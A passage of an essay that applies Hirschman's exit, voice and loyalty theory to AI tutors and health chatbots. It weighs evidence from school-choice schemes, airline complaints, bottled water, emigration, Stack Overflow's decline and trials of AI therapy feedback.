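Warren (2011), in *Voting with Your Feet*, makes a democratic case for exit, arguing that rights to leave can empower people, especially those without an effective voice, while demanding little of them. As Schoppa summarises the argument, getting a hearing in a large institution takes education, organisation and spare time, so people without them mostly keep quiet. Warren would therefore have the state provide and pay for exit, for example by giving every parent a school voucher. Vallier (2018), in *Exit, Voice, and Public Reason*, similarly argues that the pressure of people leaving a legal order sometimes changes laws more effectively than deliberation does.

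Hirschman had raised doubts about relying on exit long before this, in *Exit, Voice, and the State* (1978). He described how, among the Nambikuara of central Brazil, families unhappy with a chief could join another band. He thought that when people can easily walk away from a dispute, politics is likely to do little to settle it. He also pointed out that in modern societies the rich can move much more easily than the poor, and he blamed this unequal access to exit, made worse by racial discrimination, for the partial ruin of large American cities.

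Warren's proposal answers the complaint about inequality by paying for everybody's exit. A parent who left school at fifteen and dreads writing to the head teacher can still set up an AI tutor, perhaps for almost nothing, and it would be odd to tell that parent to rely on voice. The tutor helps the child, but it doesn't give the parent any hold over the school, as a voucher does by taking money away from the school when the child leaves.

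Schoppa doubts that even vouchers would do as much as Warren hopes. No health-care provider depends much on a single patient, especially if another takes their place. Most families also have only a few schools or hospitals within reach, so vouchers may produce a handful of comfortable local providers instead of the competition economists envision.

### East Germany in 1989

For most of its forty years, East Germany looked like a good example of exit weakening voice. Citizens who got across the border could automatically become West Germans, and they kept their language and much of their culture. Even after the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, at least 10,000 people a year emigrated to West Germany, and the East German government encouraged some of its loudest critics to join them. There was little open opposition after the failed uprising of 1953, even as discontent periodically erupted in neighbouring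 communist states.

In 1989 Hungary opened its border with Austria. Tens of thousands of East Germans left that way, while others protested in Leipzig and East Berlin. Hirschman had mainly treated emigration and protest as alternatives, but together they had brought down the regime, so he returned to his theory in *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic* (1993). He wondered how the two could work "hand in glove" after undermining each other for four decades.

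Clark and colleagues argue that the open border gave East Germans a credible threat to leave for the first time since the Wall went up. Citizens used that threat to make demands, and by giving way, the government showed that it had depended on them all along. Their earlier silence had misled observers into thinking that the regime could do without their support.

Gehlbach is less sure, because in that model an easier exit should by itself have made people less likely to organise, so something else must have outweighed that effect. Protest may have seemed less dangerous after the Soviet Union declined to intervene in Poland and Hungary, or the leadership may have begun to fear losing its people more. People who stayed may also have learned from the departures that their neighbours were unhappy too, and Hirschman argued that the government's failure to stop people leaving revealed a general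 decline in its authority.

The people who left were mostly different from the people who marched. Hirschman recorded in his notes that some demonstrators shouted that they wanted to get out, while others shouted that they were staying. Activists in Leipzig later told him that the second slogan could mean "you won't get rid of us". People who were more attached to the place felt a growing need to speak as others fled. This is loyalty much as Hirschman had described it in 1970, and the game of Clark and colleagues cannot represent it.

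Local evidence partly supports each theory. Gehlbach reports a study by Steven Pfaff and Hyojoung Kim, which found that higher emigration went with more protest in places where few people were leaving, and with less protest where many were. *A Little Lift in the Iron Curtain* looks at an earlier reform that forced East Germany to issue more exit visas. The resulting wave of emigration reduced participation in the 1989 revolution, as Hirschman's original theory predicts. But letting some people go also made others want to follow, which partly offset that effect.

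AI differs from the East German case in one important way, because people can turn to it without anyone noticing. Departures from East Germany were news, and they showed both the government and the neighbours that something was wrong. A family that starts using an AI tutor at home tells nobody, so the parents next door may go on thinking their child is the only one who doesn't understand fractions.

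### Reform may be least likely in the middle

Schoppa thinks that the formal models leave out half of Hirschman's argument. They treat politics as a fight over a fixed set of benefits, and they assume that the government already knows how its policies affect people and that people have already solved the problem of acting together. Given those assumptions, it is not surprising that only a threat to leave has any effect.

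Schoppa argues that having no way out can itself bring people together. He borrows an example from the political scientist Luis Medina, in which a dictator wonders whether he can safely multiply the price of water by five. Everyone has to buy water and nobody can get it elsewhere, so a rise that large might push a whole city into revolt. A cautious dictator would double the price, watch for the first signs of organisation, and stop there. The protesters have influence even if they are too weak to overthrow him, because he learns from them how much people can bear.

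Governments may also want that information for reasons that citizens share. Schoppa cites work by Ahmed and Stasavage on agricultural societies, where rulers were more likely to set up councils when they had trouble judging how much tax the peasants could afford. A ruler who taxed away the seed corn would have nothing to tax the following year. Elected governments have more obvious reasons to want to know that a school is failing.

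Schoppa combines the two theories in a curve relating the chance of reform to the cost of leaving. When leaving costs almost nothing, reform is likely because the institution fears losing people. As the cost rises, the chance drops steeply and stays low through the middle of the range, where leaving is too costly to be much of a threat but still possible enough to keep people from organising. The chance rises again as leaving becomes harder, and is highest where there is no way out. The dip exists because people can stay and say nothing, which is called silent non-exit. If they had to either leave or complain, less of one would mean more of the other.

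The curve is based on reasoning, not measurements, and Schoppa calls for experiments and observational studies to test it. The right-hand end deserves less confidence than the left. It probably fails for prisons, and holds only where people are free to organise and someone in charge would benefit from listening.

Pressure is high at the left-hand end of the curve, where leaving is easy, because the institution loses people. AI tutors are easy to switch to, but a school keeps its students if they exit only partially, using a tutor while staying enrolled. Their parents also have little reason to organise. If both halves of Schoppa's argument are right, an almost free AI substitute could leave a school under as little pressure as one in the middle of the curve.

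### How a school or clinic differs from the game

Clark and colleagues acknowledge that their biggest departure from Hirschman is to model a government that has deliberately taken something and would like to keep it, whereas the lapses in his book were accidental. Their game fits a school that cut lessons to save money reasonably well, but it fits poorly when a clinic's new booking system starts losing appointments, because the clinic gains nothing from the fault.

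The result changes if the institution would rather fix a problem than leave it alone. Let G be what the institution gains by not fixing it, which the original game sets at 1. If a patient will stay regardless, the clinic gets G + L by ignoring the complaint and L by acting on it. When G is below 0, because the problem is easy to fix and the staff hate running a clinic badly, the clinic acts once someone tells it about the problem. It does so whether or not the patient could leave or has an AI alternative at home.

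When an institution means well, the danger from AI is the one Hirschman described, that nobody tells the institution what is wrong. A person whose AI substitute is worth P will complain only if 1 − c is greater than P, where c measures how hard it is to complain. If c is 0.3, someone with a substitute worth 0.6 still complains, but someone with a substitute worth 0.8 doesn't. If c falls to 0.1, both complain. Making complaint easier is therefore most useful in institutions that want to know what is wrong, and there it helps even people who could never leave.

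Most schools probably have some problems of each kind. A head teacher will want to hear about a broken heater, but may be much less eager to hear that a colleague of twenty years can't explain fractions. Training costs money, the conversation will be unpleasant, and the union may get involved. The bad teaching may begin as an accident, but by the third letter of complaint the school may have decided to tolerate it.

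The game also has only one citizen, or a group that has already managed to act together. Clark and colleagues say in a note that they set aside the difficulties of collective action, but for a school these are most of the problem. Suppose it would cost the school 1 to fix its maths teaching and 0.2 to lose any one family. A single family has no leverage, but six families who threaten to leave together could cost the school 1.2, so it would give in. If two of them get AI tutors and drop out, the other four can threaten a loss of only 0.8, which is less than the cost of fixing the teaching, and the school can ignore them. Those four have lost their influence because of AI tutors that they may not be able to afford themselves.

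The school might also deal with a complaint by moving one child into a better class. In the game, yielding restores the benefit to whoever complained, and no one else is involved. A real head teacher can satisfy the parents who could leave and do nothing for the rest, so their threat to leave can work without helping the other twenty-nine children.

People can also put pressure on a public service without leaving it, by going to an inspector or a court, or by voting against the councillors who run it. Clark and colleagues would count that vote as a form of exit, so their claim that voice needs exit is narrower than it sounds. In this sense, parents in a town with only one school can still threaten exit if enough of them base their vote on schools. An AI tutor doesn't take the vote away, but parents whose child is now doing well in maths may base theirs on something else.

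## What earlier substitutes did to complaint and quality

People could leave a bad service long before AI. Parents paid for private schools, passengers booked with other airlines, households bought bottled water, and Swedish farm workers emigrated to America. If Hirschman was right, the most demanding users should have left first, complaints should have fallen, and the service should have got worse for those who stayed.

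Economists and political scientists have tested parts of this sequence separately. The main studies of schools measure quality but have no data on complaints, and the largest study of complaints doesn't measure whether the complaints improved anything.

### When schools lose pupils and money

In 2001, Florida announced a full tax credit for companies that donated to scholarship charities. The charities used the money to send children from low-income families to private schools. They paid for 15,585 scholarships in 2002–03 and 108,098 in 2017–18.

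Figlio, Hart and Karbownik (2023), in *Effects of Maturing Private School Choice Programs on Public School Students*, studied the children who stayed in state schools, using linked school and birth records for about 1.2 million pupils in grades 3 to 8 (roughly ages eight to fourteen). State schools that had many private schools nearby in 2000, before the scheme existed, stood to lose more pupils as it grew. If that threat makes schools try harder, pupils at these schools should improve faster than pupils elsewhere. The study compared each child's results across years, so a school couldn't appear to improve merely because its weaker pupils had left.

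Pupils at the threatened schools did improve faster. Each time the scheme grew by 10%, their combined maths and reading scores gained only an extra 0.5% of a standard deviation. By 2013–14, however, the scheme was nearly four times its original size, and the extra gain since 2002–03 had reached about 14% of a standard deviation, enough to move a child from the 50th percentile to about the 56th. Suspensions and absences also fell, and children from poorer families gained the most.

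This counts against premise 5, that less feedback makes an institution worse for those who still need it. Tens of thousands of children left, and the schools they might have attended seem to have improved. Hirschman had expected the loss of vocal parents to outweigh any pressure to improve from falling enrolment. But premise 2 didn't hold in Florida, because school districts lost state funding for pupils who moved to private schools. The scheme also served low-income families, which may not have included many of the well-connected parents Hirschman had in mind.

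Figlio and colleagues credit competition after ruling out some other explanations. Class sizes fell by only about 0.02 of a pupil for each 10% that the scheme grew, and the backgrounds of the remaining classmates barely changed. Their data can't show what happened to complaints. Parents may have stopped writing letters while the threat to the budget put the same pressure on schools, or head teachers may have started to answer the letters they got. The study also measures only how much more some schools gained than others, so it would have missed any benefit or harm that was equal across all Florida schools.

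The average also obscures a split in the grades, from A to F, that Florida gives its schools. Where competition was stronger, the scheme's growth made both an A and a D or F more likely, each by about 0.2 percentage points for every 10% of growth. The grades depend on which pupils are enrolled, so a school could drop to a D because its better pupils had left, even if its teaching hadn't changed. But the pattern would be much the same if most schools responded to competition and a few declined in the way Hirschman described.

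### When the town hall can cover the loss

Chile tried something much larger in 1981, when its military government handed state schools to the municipalities and began paying private schools the same amount per pupil as municipal schools. More than a thousand private schools opened, and private schools' share of pupils rose from 20% to 40% by 1988.

*When Schools Compete, How Do They Compete?* (Hsieh and Urquiola, 2003) compared about 150 Chilean municipalities where private schooling had grown by widely different amounts. Between 1982 and 1988, average test scores rose no faster where private schooling had grown most. In municipalities where it grew by one standard deviation more, grade repetition increased by about a quarter of a standard deviation more. In international tests, the median Chilean pupil did no better against pupils from twelve other countries in 1999 than in 1970.

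Funding followed pupils in Chile too, but it passed through municipal education budgets, which could cover a school's losses. The number of municipal schools barely fell even as their pupils left. Hsieh and Urquiola suggest that these schools may therefore have had little incentive to compete. The Nigerian railway was in a similar position, since its managers expected the treasury to cover its losses.

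The families who left were also closer to the ones Hirschman worried about. Hsieh and Urquiola describe an exodus of middle-class pupils. Where private enrolment was one standard deviation higher, parents at municipal schools had incomes about 0.4 standard deviations lower, relative to the local average. Test scores at municipal schools also fell further behind the local average where private schools grew more.

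That last result looks like the decline Hirschman predicted, but it may partly or wholly reflect which pupils left. For example, if a town's municipal school has 100 pupils, of whom 20 score 80 in maths and 80 score 50, its average is 56. If the 20 stronger pupils then move to a private school, the municipal average falls to 50, although no child has learned any less.

This is why the study relies on the average for all pupils in a municipality, private ones included. But that average can hide a loss to the pupils who stay. Suppose the 20 who leave the town's municipal school now score 88, while the other 80 drop to 48 because nobody is pressing the school to improve. The town's average is still 56. Chile's flat averages are compatible with Hirschman's theory, but also with little change for anyone. Hsieh and Urquiola found the same pattern after adjusting for earlier trends, but they also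 can't rule out that private schools grew most in places where results were already getting worse.

Florida and Chile differ in too many other ways for us to conclude that state schools improved in Florida because they lost money, and failed to improve in Chile because they were protected. Far more pupils left state schools in Chile, they came from richer families, and many private schools there could choose whom to admit, which Florida's generally couldn't.

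Most studies have found results closer to Florida's than to Chile's. Jabbar, Fong and colleagues (2022), in *The Competitive Effects of School Choice on Student Achievement*, combined the results of earlier studies and found small positive effects of competition, with some evidence that they varied with the type of policy and the pupils involved. *The 123s of School Choice* (2026), published by EdChoice, an American group that campaigns for private school choice, gives a more favourable summary, counting 27 of 30 studies as finding some positive effect on pupils in state schools. A study needs only one positive result to be included in the 27, so the count shows little about how large or consistent the effects are. Lubienski (2023), in *NEPC Review*, examined an earlier edition and described the underlying research as "varied and often contested".

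State schools may have improved because they feared losing pupils to private schools, even though those schools did no better on state tests. A researcher interviewed by Education Week (2026) said that earlier American schemes tended to have "neutral to negative" effects on the state test scores of the children who used them, perhaps partly because private schools don't teach to the state's standards.

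### Who leaves

Premise 3 is that the people who withdraw include the institution's most effective critics. Researchers usually know the income and education of the people who withdraw, but not whether they used to complain.

In Stockholm, *School Choice at a Cost?* compared 780 pupils from disadvantaged areas who had moved school with 1,325 who had stayed. At least one parent had been to university in 54% of the movers' families, compared with 37% of the stayers'. The movers also had higher grades, averaging 8.3 on a scale up to 15, compared with 6.7 for the stayers. Hirschman expected such families to leave first. A parent with a degree may also find it easier to write to a head teacher, but nobody counted how many letters parents wrote. The pupils were in ninth grade when researchers collected the data, so the movers' new schools may have produced some of the difference in grades.

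Losing the loudest parents might even help quieter families get a hearing. Martin, in *Spillovers from Voice and Exit*, argues that attention is scarce, so one person's voice makes another's less effective. A parent who talks for half of a governors' meeting takes time from everyone else. Martin also thinks that one person's ability to leave helps those who stay, because the organisation has to compete to keep them all.

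This objection has some force against premise 3, but how much depends on what the loud parents were saying. If they wanted more places in the top set for their own children, the rest of the class may be better off without them. But if they were saying that the maths teacher couldn't explain fractions, the other twenty-nine children have lost someone who was complaining on their behalf. Martin accepts that voice isn't a contest when it conveys information that both sides can use. The argument is conceptual, so it doesn't measure which kind of complaint is more common.

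Keith Dowding and Peter John's five-year panel of British citizens comes closer to the evidence required for premise 3, because it followed the same people's dealings with public services over time. But Martin cites their work as an example of research that focuses on how people choose between exit and voice and leaves aside how the choice affects others. A panel of individuals can show that people who go private complain less afterwards, but researchers would also need to follow the local school to find out whether it got worse as a result.

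### Complaints about late flights

Complaints are hard to study because companies don't like to publish them. In *Exit, Tweets and Loyalty*, Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman (2017) avoided this problem by collecting about four million tweets to or about the seven largest American airlines between August 2012 and July 2014. They worked out where many of the passengers lived, and counted how many of each airline's flights were cancelled or left more than fifteen minutes late. Then they compared different airlines in the same city on the same day, so that a snowstorm affecting every airline wouldn't distort the results.

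Passengers tweeted more when an airline's flights were late, but the effect was modest. A one standard deviation increase in delays and cancellations brought 0.078 standard deviations more tweets. The response was much stronger where one airline dominated. Compared with the response for airlines running less than 15% of a city's flights, it was about 85% greater for those running 30% to 50% and more than twice as great for those running over half. The Rotman School of Management gives a lower figure of about 50% more complaints for the dominant carrier. *Exit, Tweets, and Loyalty* (2021), the published version of the study, reports the same pattern.

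Gans and colleagues explain this by how much the airline loses when a passenger leaves, rather than by passengers having fewer alternatives, as a plain reading of Hirschman would suggest. Their explanation is closer to the argument that an institution listens only if it depends on its users. An airline that dominates a city can charge higher fares there, so it loses more money when a passenger goes elsewhere. It therefore has more reason to offer compensation, and passengers who expect this have more reason to complain. Digitopoly's *Exit, Tweets and Loyalty* (2017) explains that a firm with market power would like to talk before the customer leaves. The model needs at least two airlines, because a passenger with no alternative can't threaten to leave.

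The airlines' replies give this explanation some support. They answered about 21% of tweets, and were more likely to answer passengers who came from cities where they ran many of the flights or who mentioned a frequent-flyer scheme. These are the customers an airline would most want to keep. Both explanations could be true, since some passengers in a city dominated by one airline may complain because they expect an answer, and others because they have no other airline to switch to.

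Gans and colleagues also discuss a study by Beard, Macher and Mayo, which found fewer complaints to the US telecoms regulator in more competitive markets. People who write to a regulator aren't relying on the company's goodwill, so the company's wish to keep valuable customers is a less obvious explanation for this finding. Hirschman's original idea, that people with other options don't bother to complain, fits it more easily.

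Neither result shows that complaint improves a service. One question raised in Miller's (2016) conference discussion of the airline study was whether voice helps to discipline firms at all. The study treats late flights as the cause of the tweets and doesn't test whether an airline's flights ran on time more often after the tweets. An airline may satisfy a passenger with a polite reply on Twitter without making its flights more punctual.

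Either explanation predicts fewer letters to a school whose families use AI tutors, because the families have less need to complain and the school has no funding at stake.

### Bottled water

A household that buys bottled water because it distrusts the tap still washes, cooks and flushes with the public supply and still pays the bill, so the utility loses hardly any income. A family that uses an AI tutor while keeping their child enrolled in school is making almost the same kind of partial exit.

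*The Profits of Distrust* (Teodoro, Zuhlke and Switzer, 2022) argues that this kind of exit reinforces itself in the United States. When tap water fails, people learn to distrust the government that supplies it. They buy water from private companies and take less part in politics, which leaves officials under less pressure to repair the pipes. In Circle of Blue's *Tap Water Failures and Distrust of Government*, Teodoro says that "to drink tap water is to trust government". People who drink tap water are also more willing than bottled-water drinkers to pay higher rates for improvements. A utility whose customers switch to bottled water could therefore lose support for investment even while they keep paying their bills.

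The people who give up tap water don't match Hirschman's picture of the demanding customer. According to Teodoro and colleagues, the companies selling water profit disproportionately from poor and minority communities. In their chapter *Speaking Up or Opting Out*, they find that ethnic and racial minorities are less likely to complain to the utility when their water fails, and attribute this to a history of marginalisation. The Center for Public Integrity's *How distrust in government leads to civic engagement* cites research finding that violations of the Safe Drinking Water Act are more common in places with larger Black and Hispanic populations.

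So these customers may not have been complaining even before they started buying bottled water. That counts against premise 3, because a utility can't lose complaints it never received. It also suggests a different way for an institution to become less answerable. People who expect officials to ignore them may buy a substitute because complaining already seems pointless.

The evidence is weakest on cause and effect. Someone who distrusts the government might buy bottled water and not vote, without either habit affecting the other. In that case, persuading them to drink tap water wouldn't get them to vote again. To test the whole cycle, researchers would need to find places where people took up bottled water for some unrelated reason, then see whether complaints fell and the pipes got worse.

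### Emigration from Sweden

*Exit, Voice, and Political Change* (2019), by the economists Mounir Karadja and Erik Prawitz, provides the strongest evidence against the idea that exit weakens voice. It examines how mass emigration to the United States in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries affected the Swedish communities that people left.

Communities that lost many people may already have been poorer or more discontented, so simply comparing them with other communities would be misleading. Karadja and Prawitz avoided this problem by using differences in emigration that came from frost and distance to a port. Severe frosts in the 1860s ruined harvests and started a wave of emigration, which was larger where people could reach a port more cheaply. Early emigrants then encouraged others to follow, so two places with equally bad frosts could end up with very different numbers of emigrants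 because one was nearer a port.

Places that lost more people later had more labour movement members, more strikers and more votes for political change. Their local governments also spent more on welfare. MacDonald's comparison of Italian provinces had instead found little militancy where emigration was high, but it had no equivalent of the frosts to separate the effect of emigration from other local differences.

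Karadja and Prawitz's result fits the theory that the power to leave strengthens voice. A landowner whose workers could sail to America had a reason to treat them better. But emigration also made labour scarcer, which would have helped workers bargain even if none of those who stayed had wanted to leave. In both explanations employers lose workers when people emigrate, whereas a school loses no pupils when families use AI tutors at home.

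### The closest precedent for AI

The older cases differ most in what the institution lost.

| Substitute | Did the institution lose income? | Who left? | Was complaint measured? | What happened to those who stayed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private schools in Florida | Yes | Low-income families | No | Their results improved modestly |
| Private schools in Chile | Yes, but municipal budgets could cover it | Mostly middle-class families | No | Unclear, with no gain across all pupils |
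| Other airlines in the US | Yes, and most where fares were high | Not measured | Yes | Not measured |
| Bottled water in the US | Very little | Disproportionately poor and minority households | Yes | Possibly worse service, but cause and effect are unclear |
| Emigration from Sweden | Employers lost workers | Not identified as critics | Yes, as strikes, membership and votes | They organised more, and welfare spending rose |

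The clearest improvements came where institutions lost something when people left. Of these substitutes, bottled water is the most like an AI tutor, because people can use it at home while the public service keeps its customers and income. However, the evidence about cause and effect is among the weakest for bottled water.

An AI tutor differs from bottled water in price. The La Follette School of Public Affairs' *Teodoro’s new book explores link between drinking water and trust in government* notes that turning to private companies for water places a heavier financial burden on consumers. A family that pays for bottled water every week still has a reason to want the pipes fixed. Private school fees and a passage to America cost much more than bottled water. A family with a nearly free AI tutor pays too little to be reminded that the school is failing.

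A limited supply of alternatives also used to slow people's exit. Chile had to open more than a thousand private schools to move a fifth of its pupils, and most of the change took several years, so municipal schools had time to notice, even if they did little about it. An AI company can take on another class of children the same evening. But because nearly everyone can have an AI tutor, the families who use one may be less unusual than those who once went private, and schools may keep a better mix of critics than they did in Chile.

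Substitutes staffed by people also drew staff away from the institutions they competed with. By 1990, the share of Chile's teachers who worked in municipal schools had fallen by 20 percentage points, in line with the loss of pupils. A family that turns to an AI tutor doesn't take a teacher away from other children, which is an advantage over private school.

The most troublesome difference may be that AI substitutes can make a decline in quality harder for inspectors to see. A laboratory can test tap water for lead however many households have switched to bottled water, but when pupils use AI tutors, a school's test results partly measure the tutors' help. In the Florida study, rising scores could be treated as a sign that state schools had improved. In a repeat of the study with AI tutors, scores could rise while the teaching got worse.

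## AI tutoring and counsel: who leaves, and what institutions stop hearing

A child who asks a chatbot about fractions might otherwise have asked the maths teacher, a friend or nobody. Premise 1 requires that AI replace human help, which happens only in the first two cases. Reported use keeps rising. Pew's poll found 54% of American teenagers using AI for schoolwork. A year later, *70% of teens admit to using AI for schoolwork* (O'Neill, 2026) reported a Common Sense Media survey that put the share at 70%, though different pollsters' figures are only roughly comparable.

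### Asking the software instead of the class

*超九成受访大学生将AI作为“全能学伴”* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,032 Chinese university students for the newspaper China Youth Daily. Nearly 99% had used AI in their studies, and 47% used it almost every day. About 49% said that when they got stuck they habitually relied on AI and didn't want to work the problem out themselves. For these students AI was replacing their own effort. That may be bad for their education, but it doesn't mean that they ask their lecturers any less.

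American undergraduates also use AI to answer conceptual questions, which lecturers do in office hours. *Impacts of AI in Higher Education* (Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon, 2026) found that students valued getting these answers in real time. Its national sample had 1,003 students (Dartmouth, 2026). But a student who likes instant answers may never have gone to office hours.

Hou, Man and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 computing undergraduates at seven North American research universities between June and October 2024 for *All Roads Lead to ChatGPT*. They asked the students to compare help from AI with help from classmates, instructors and the internet. Thirteen described requests for help that now went through AI. One said that a student who admitted to struggling would probably be told to "just ChatGPT that". Another, who had never used AI, would ask friends for a push in the right direction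 and get AI-generated code instead.

That student was in much the same position as the other twenty-nine children in the maths class. Her friends' habits had changed, and she got less of their help whether or not she used AI herself.

Class chat servers had gone quiet too. One student remembered a lot of people asking about labs and homework, but said that in newer classes nobody really talked. Another had stopped browsing classmates' questions on Slack and Piazza after starting to use ChatGPT. Students who never post on a class forum can still learn from the answers there, and lecturers can see which assignments are causing trouble. When a student asks a chatbot instead, classmates and lecturers never see the question.

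A study of seventeen volunteers can't show how common these changes are, and Hou and colleagues call them anecdotal. Their interviews were mainly about relations between students, so they are better evidence that AI replaces help from classmates than that it replaces help from teachers.

### The fall in questions on Stack Overflow

Programmers have left a much fuller record on Stack Overflow, a public website where they have asked and answered questions since 2008. Activity on the site fell by 25% within six months of OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022, according to research cited in *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026), with the largest drops in posts about the most widely used programming languages.

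Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, examined over two million questions from 2020 to 2025 to see which kinds people had stopped asking. They used AI to sort a random sample of 54,600 by difficulty. Basic questions fell from about 33% of the sample before ChatGPT to under 7% three years later, while advanced questions rose from 15% to nearly 54%. The decline in easier questions was concentrated in subjects that the site already covered heavily. Chatbots could answer these questions partly because AI companies had trained models on the answers people had posted publicly on the site.

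These are shares of a shrinking total, so the number of advanced questions may not have grown. If the total fell by about 72%, a rise in their share from 15% to 54% would leave their number unchanged.

People may still be asking each other for help in some places. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) tracked 26 Reddit communities where people ask for practical advice, including on law, medicine and personal finance. It compared them with 90 hobby communities, such as knitting and houseplants, that a chatbot could less easily replace. In the six months after ChatGPT's release, posts in the advice communities rose by about 5% relative to the hobby ones, compared with the same months a year earlier. The results rule out a relative fall of more than 3.4%.

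Ibrahim and Zaki also repeated the comparison for 66 dates before ChatGPT existed, and found apparent effects as large as those in published studies of ChatGPT. Different kinds of community had been growing or shrinking at different rates before the launch. For example, posts in communities where people ask questions out of curiosity fell by 18% after the launch, but they had already been falling at about that rate.

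This makes the estimates of how much AI reduced activity on Stack Overflow less secure, because they don't compare it with similar communities that AI couldn't easily replace. The change in what people ask there is harder to dismiss, because Han and colleagues found no similar shift in topics from 2019 to 2022. Stack Overflow and Reddit may also meet different needs. Someone in a dispute with a landlord may want to hear from a person who has been through one, while a programmer looking for a misplaced bracket probably doesn't care who finds it. The main Reddit comparison also covers only the first months after ChatGPT's release, so it is weaker evidence about what people do in 2026.

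On a smaller site, people who kept asking questions waited longer for answers. *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026) covers ten years of a question site for people who write software for Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network. Developers posted 8,316 questions in 2022 and 873 in 2025, while the median wait for a first answer grew from 3.4 hours to 12.8. This fits Premise 5, which predicts that service will get worse for those who stay. But the experts had started to disappear before ChatGPT. Members with the highest reputation scores wrote 54% of accepted answers in 2020 and 11% in 2022. AI can't explain that loss, and the loss alone could have lengthened the waits.

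### Appointments that people skip

Health surveys come closer to measuring substitution, because Gallup asked people whether AI had led them to skip visits. West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026) reports that a quarter of the 5,660 US adults surveyed in late 2025 had used AI for health information or advice. Among those who had done so in the past month, 84% still saw a health care provider, while 14% said AI's advice had led them not to see one they otherwise would have seen.

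The same group's answers include examples of all three uses of AI:

| Use of AI | What recent users reported |
|---|---|
| Substitution | 14% skipped a visit they would otherwise have made |
| Addition | 59% used it for research before seeing a doctor, and 56% afterwards |
| First-time access | 16% couldn't get access to a provider, and 14% couldn't pay for a visit |

The groups overlap because people could give several reasons, and someone who can't afford a visit this month may still have a regular doctor. But premise 1 appears to hold for roughly one recent user in seven. That figure depends on people's guesses about what they would have done without AI, and it doesn't separate skipped visits that mattered from those for sore throats that would have cleared up anyway.

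People who ask AI for health advice seem less likely to follow up with a professional when the problem concerns their mental health. In a poll of 1,343 US adults in early 2026, the health research organisation KFF (2026) found that 29% had used AI for advice about physical health in the past year and 16% for mental health. Of those who asked about physical health, 58% later followed up with a professional, compared with 42% of those who asked about mental health. Another KFF (2026) poll, published in June, found that 29% of adults used AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier.

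Someone who doesn't follow up may not have had a service to leave. In the earlier KFF poll, 30% of uninsured adults had used AI for mental health advice, compared with 14% of insured adults. Among all users of AI for health, 19% gave the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason for using it, and 18% said they had no regular provider or couldn't get an appointment. *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents* notes that 40% of American adolescents with a major depressive episode in the past year received no mental health care, so any of them who confide in a chatbot aren't leaving a therapist to do so.

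About 37% of adults in Britain have turned to chatbots for mental health support, often because of long waits, according to *Generative AI as a de facto mental health provider*. Such estimates vary widely with the people surveyed. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* lists results ranging from 5% of a sample of US students in early 2024 to 49% of US adults with a past or present mental health condition.

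Some young people who already get mental health care also ask chatbots for advice. McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, surveyed 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 in November 2025. About 19% had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, up from 13% in a similar survey a year earlier. Among those who had spoken to a physician about their mental health in the past six months, the share was 28%. The survey's figures imply that about 30% of the chatbot users had recently spoken to a physician. It is unknown how many of the other 70% would have spoken to one without a chatbot.

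### How good a chatbot is as a counsellor

Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring (2026), in *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder*, tested AI on one part of a therapist's job, writing feedback on patients' exercises. They enrolled 263 adults with social anxiety in a trial of a nine-week online course of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), in which people face situations they fear and question the thoughts behind the fear. Four groups received weekly feedback, two from AI and two from therapists. The researchers told half of these participants the truth about who wrote it and misled the rest, to separate the effect of the feedback's quality from the effect of people's expectations. A fifth group took the course without feedback, and a sixth was put on a waiting list.

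In Stockholm University's *AI or human?* (2026), average scores on a 68-point social anxiety scale fell from around 40 to about 28 with AI feedback and about 26 with therapists. The difference was not statistically significant, but the trial did not show that AI was as good. The researchers had decided in advance to treat AI as no worse if they could rule out a disadvantage of more than 3.3 points, and the results were compatible with one of up to 5.9. The trial had stopped early, with far fewer than the 480 participants planned.

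A licensed psychologist read every AI message before it went out, and none needed changing. Some patients wrote back that nobody had ever understood them so well. Patients who receive AI feedback this way haven't left the clinic. They still send their homework there, and staff can see if someone is unhappy or getting worse.

Chatbots that work alone have a weaker record. *Anna vs. Judith* compared two AI-delivered therapies with a waiting list among 102 adults with social anxiety. After four weeks all three groups had improved, and neither therapy group had improved significantly more than the waiting list. A month later, one therapy group was doing better than the waiting list.

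*Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) compared a therapy chatbot, ordinary ChatGPT and no treatment in 147 adults. After three weeks, both chatbot groups had lower scores than the untreated group on one depression questionnaire. Neither chatbot had a significant effect on anxiety, well-being or a second measure of depression, and the therapy chatbot did no better than ChatGPT. The trial ran in late 2024 and early 2025, so newer models may do better.

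Reviews that combine many trials find similar results. Yesil (2026), in *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value*, summarises a *Journal of Medical Internet Research* review of 20 trials, which found a small improvement in depression, about 0.2 standard deviations, and no significant improvement in anxiety. Fourteen of the trials had a high risk of bias. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* reports a larger benefit for depression, 0.4 standard deviations, and almost none for anxiety.

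Users rate chatbots more highly than these results might suggest. In the survey by McBain and colleagues, 92% of young people who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice found it at least somewhat helpful. Whether people complain depends more on how helpful they think the chatbot is than on how much it would help them in a trial. A patient whose anxiety is no better, but who feels listened to every night, has less reason to ring the clinic and demand an earlier appointment.

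### Whether the critics are leaving

*Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* cites research finding that the decline on Stack Overflow was concentrated among newer users with few ties to the community, while experienced contributors stayed active. This goes against premise 3, that the best critics leave, because the experienced contributors are the ones who know the site well enough to argue about how its managers run it.

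The site may still have lost useful feedback. Experts have forgotten what it was like not to understand software instructions, so they can easily miss what confuses beginners. The people who write those instructions can learn from a stream of basic questions, even when the questions aren't meant as criticism.

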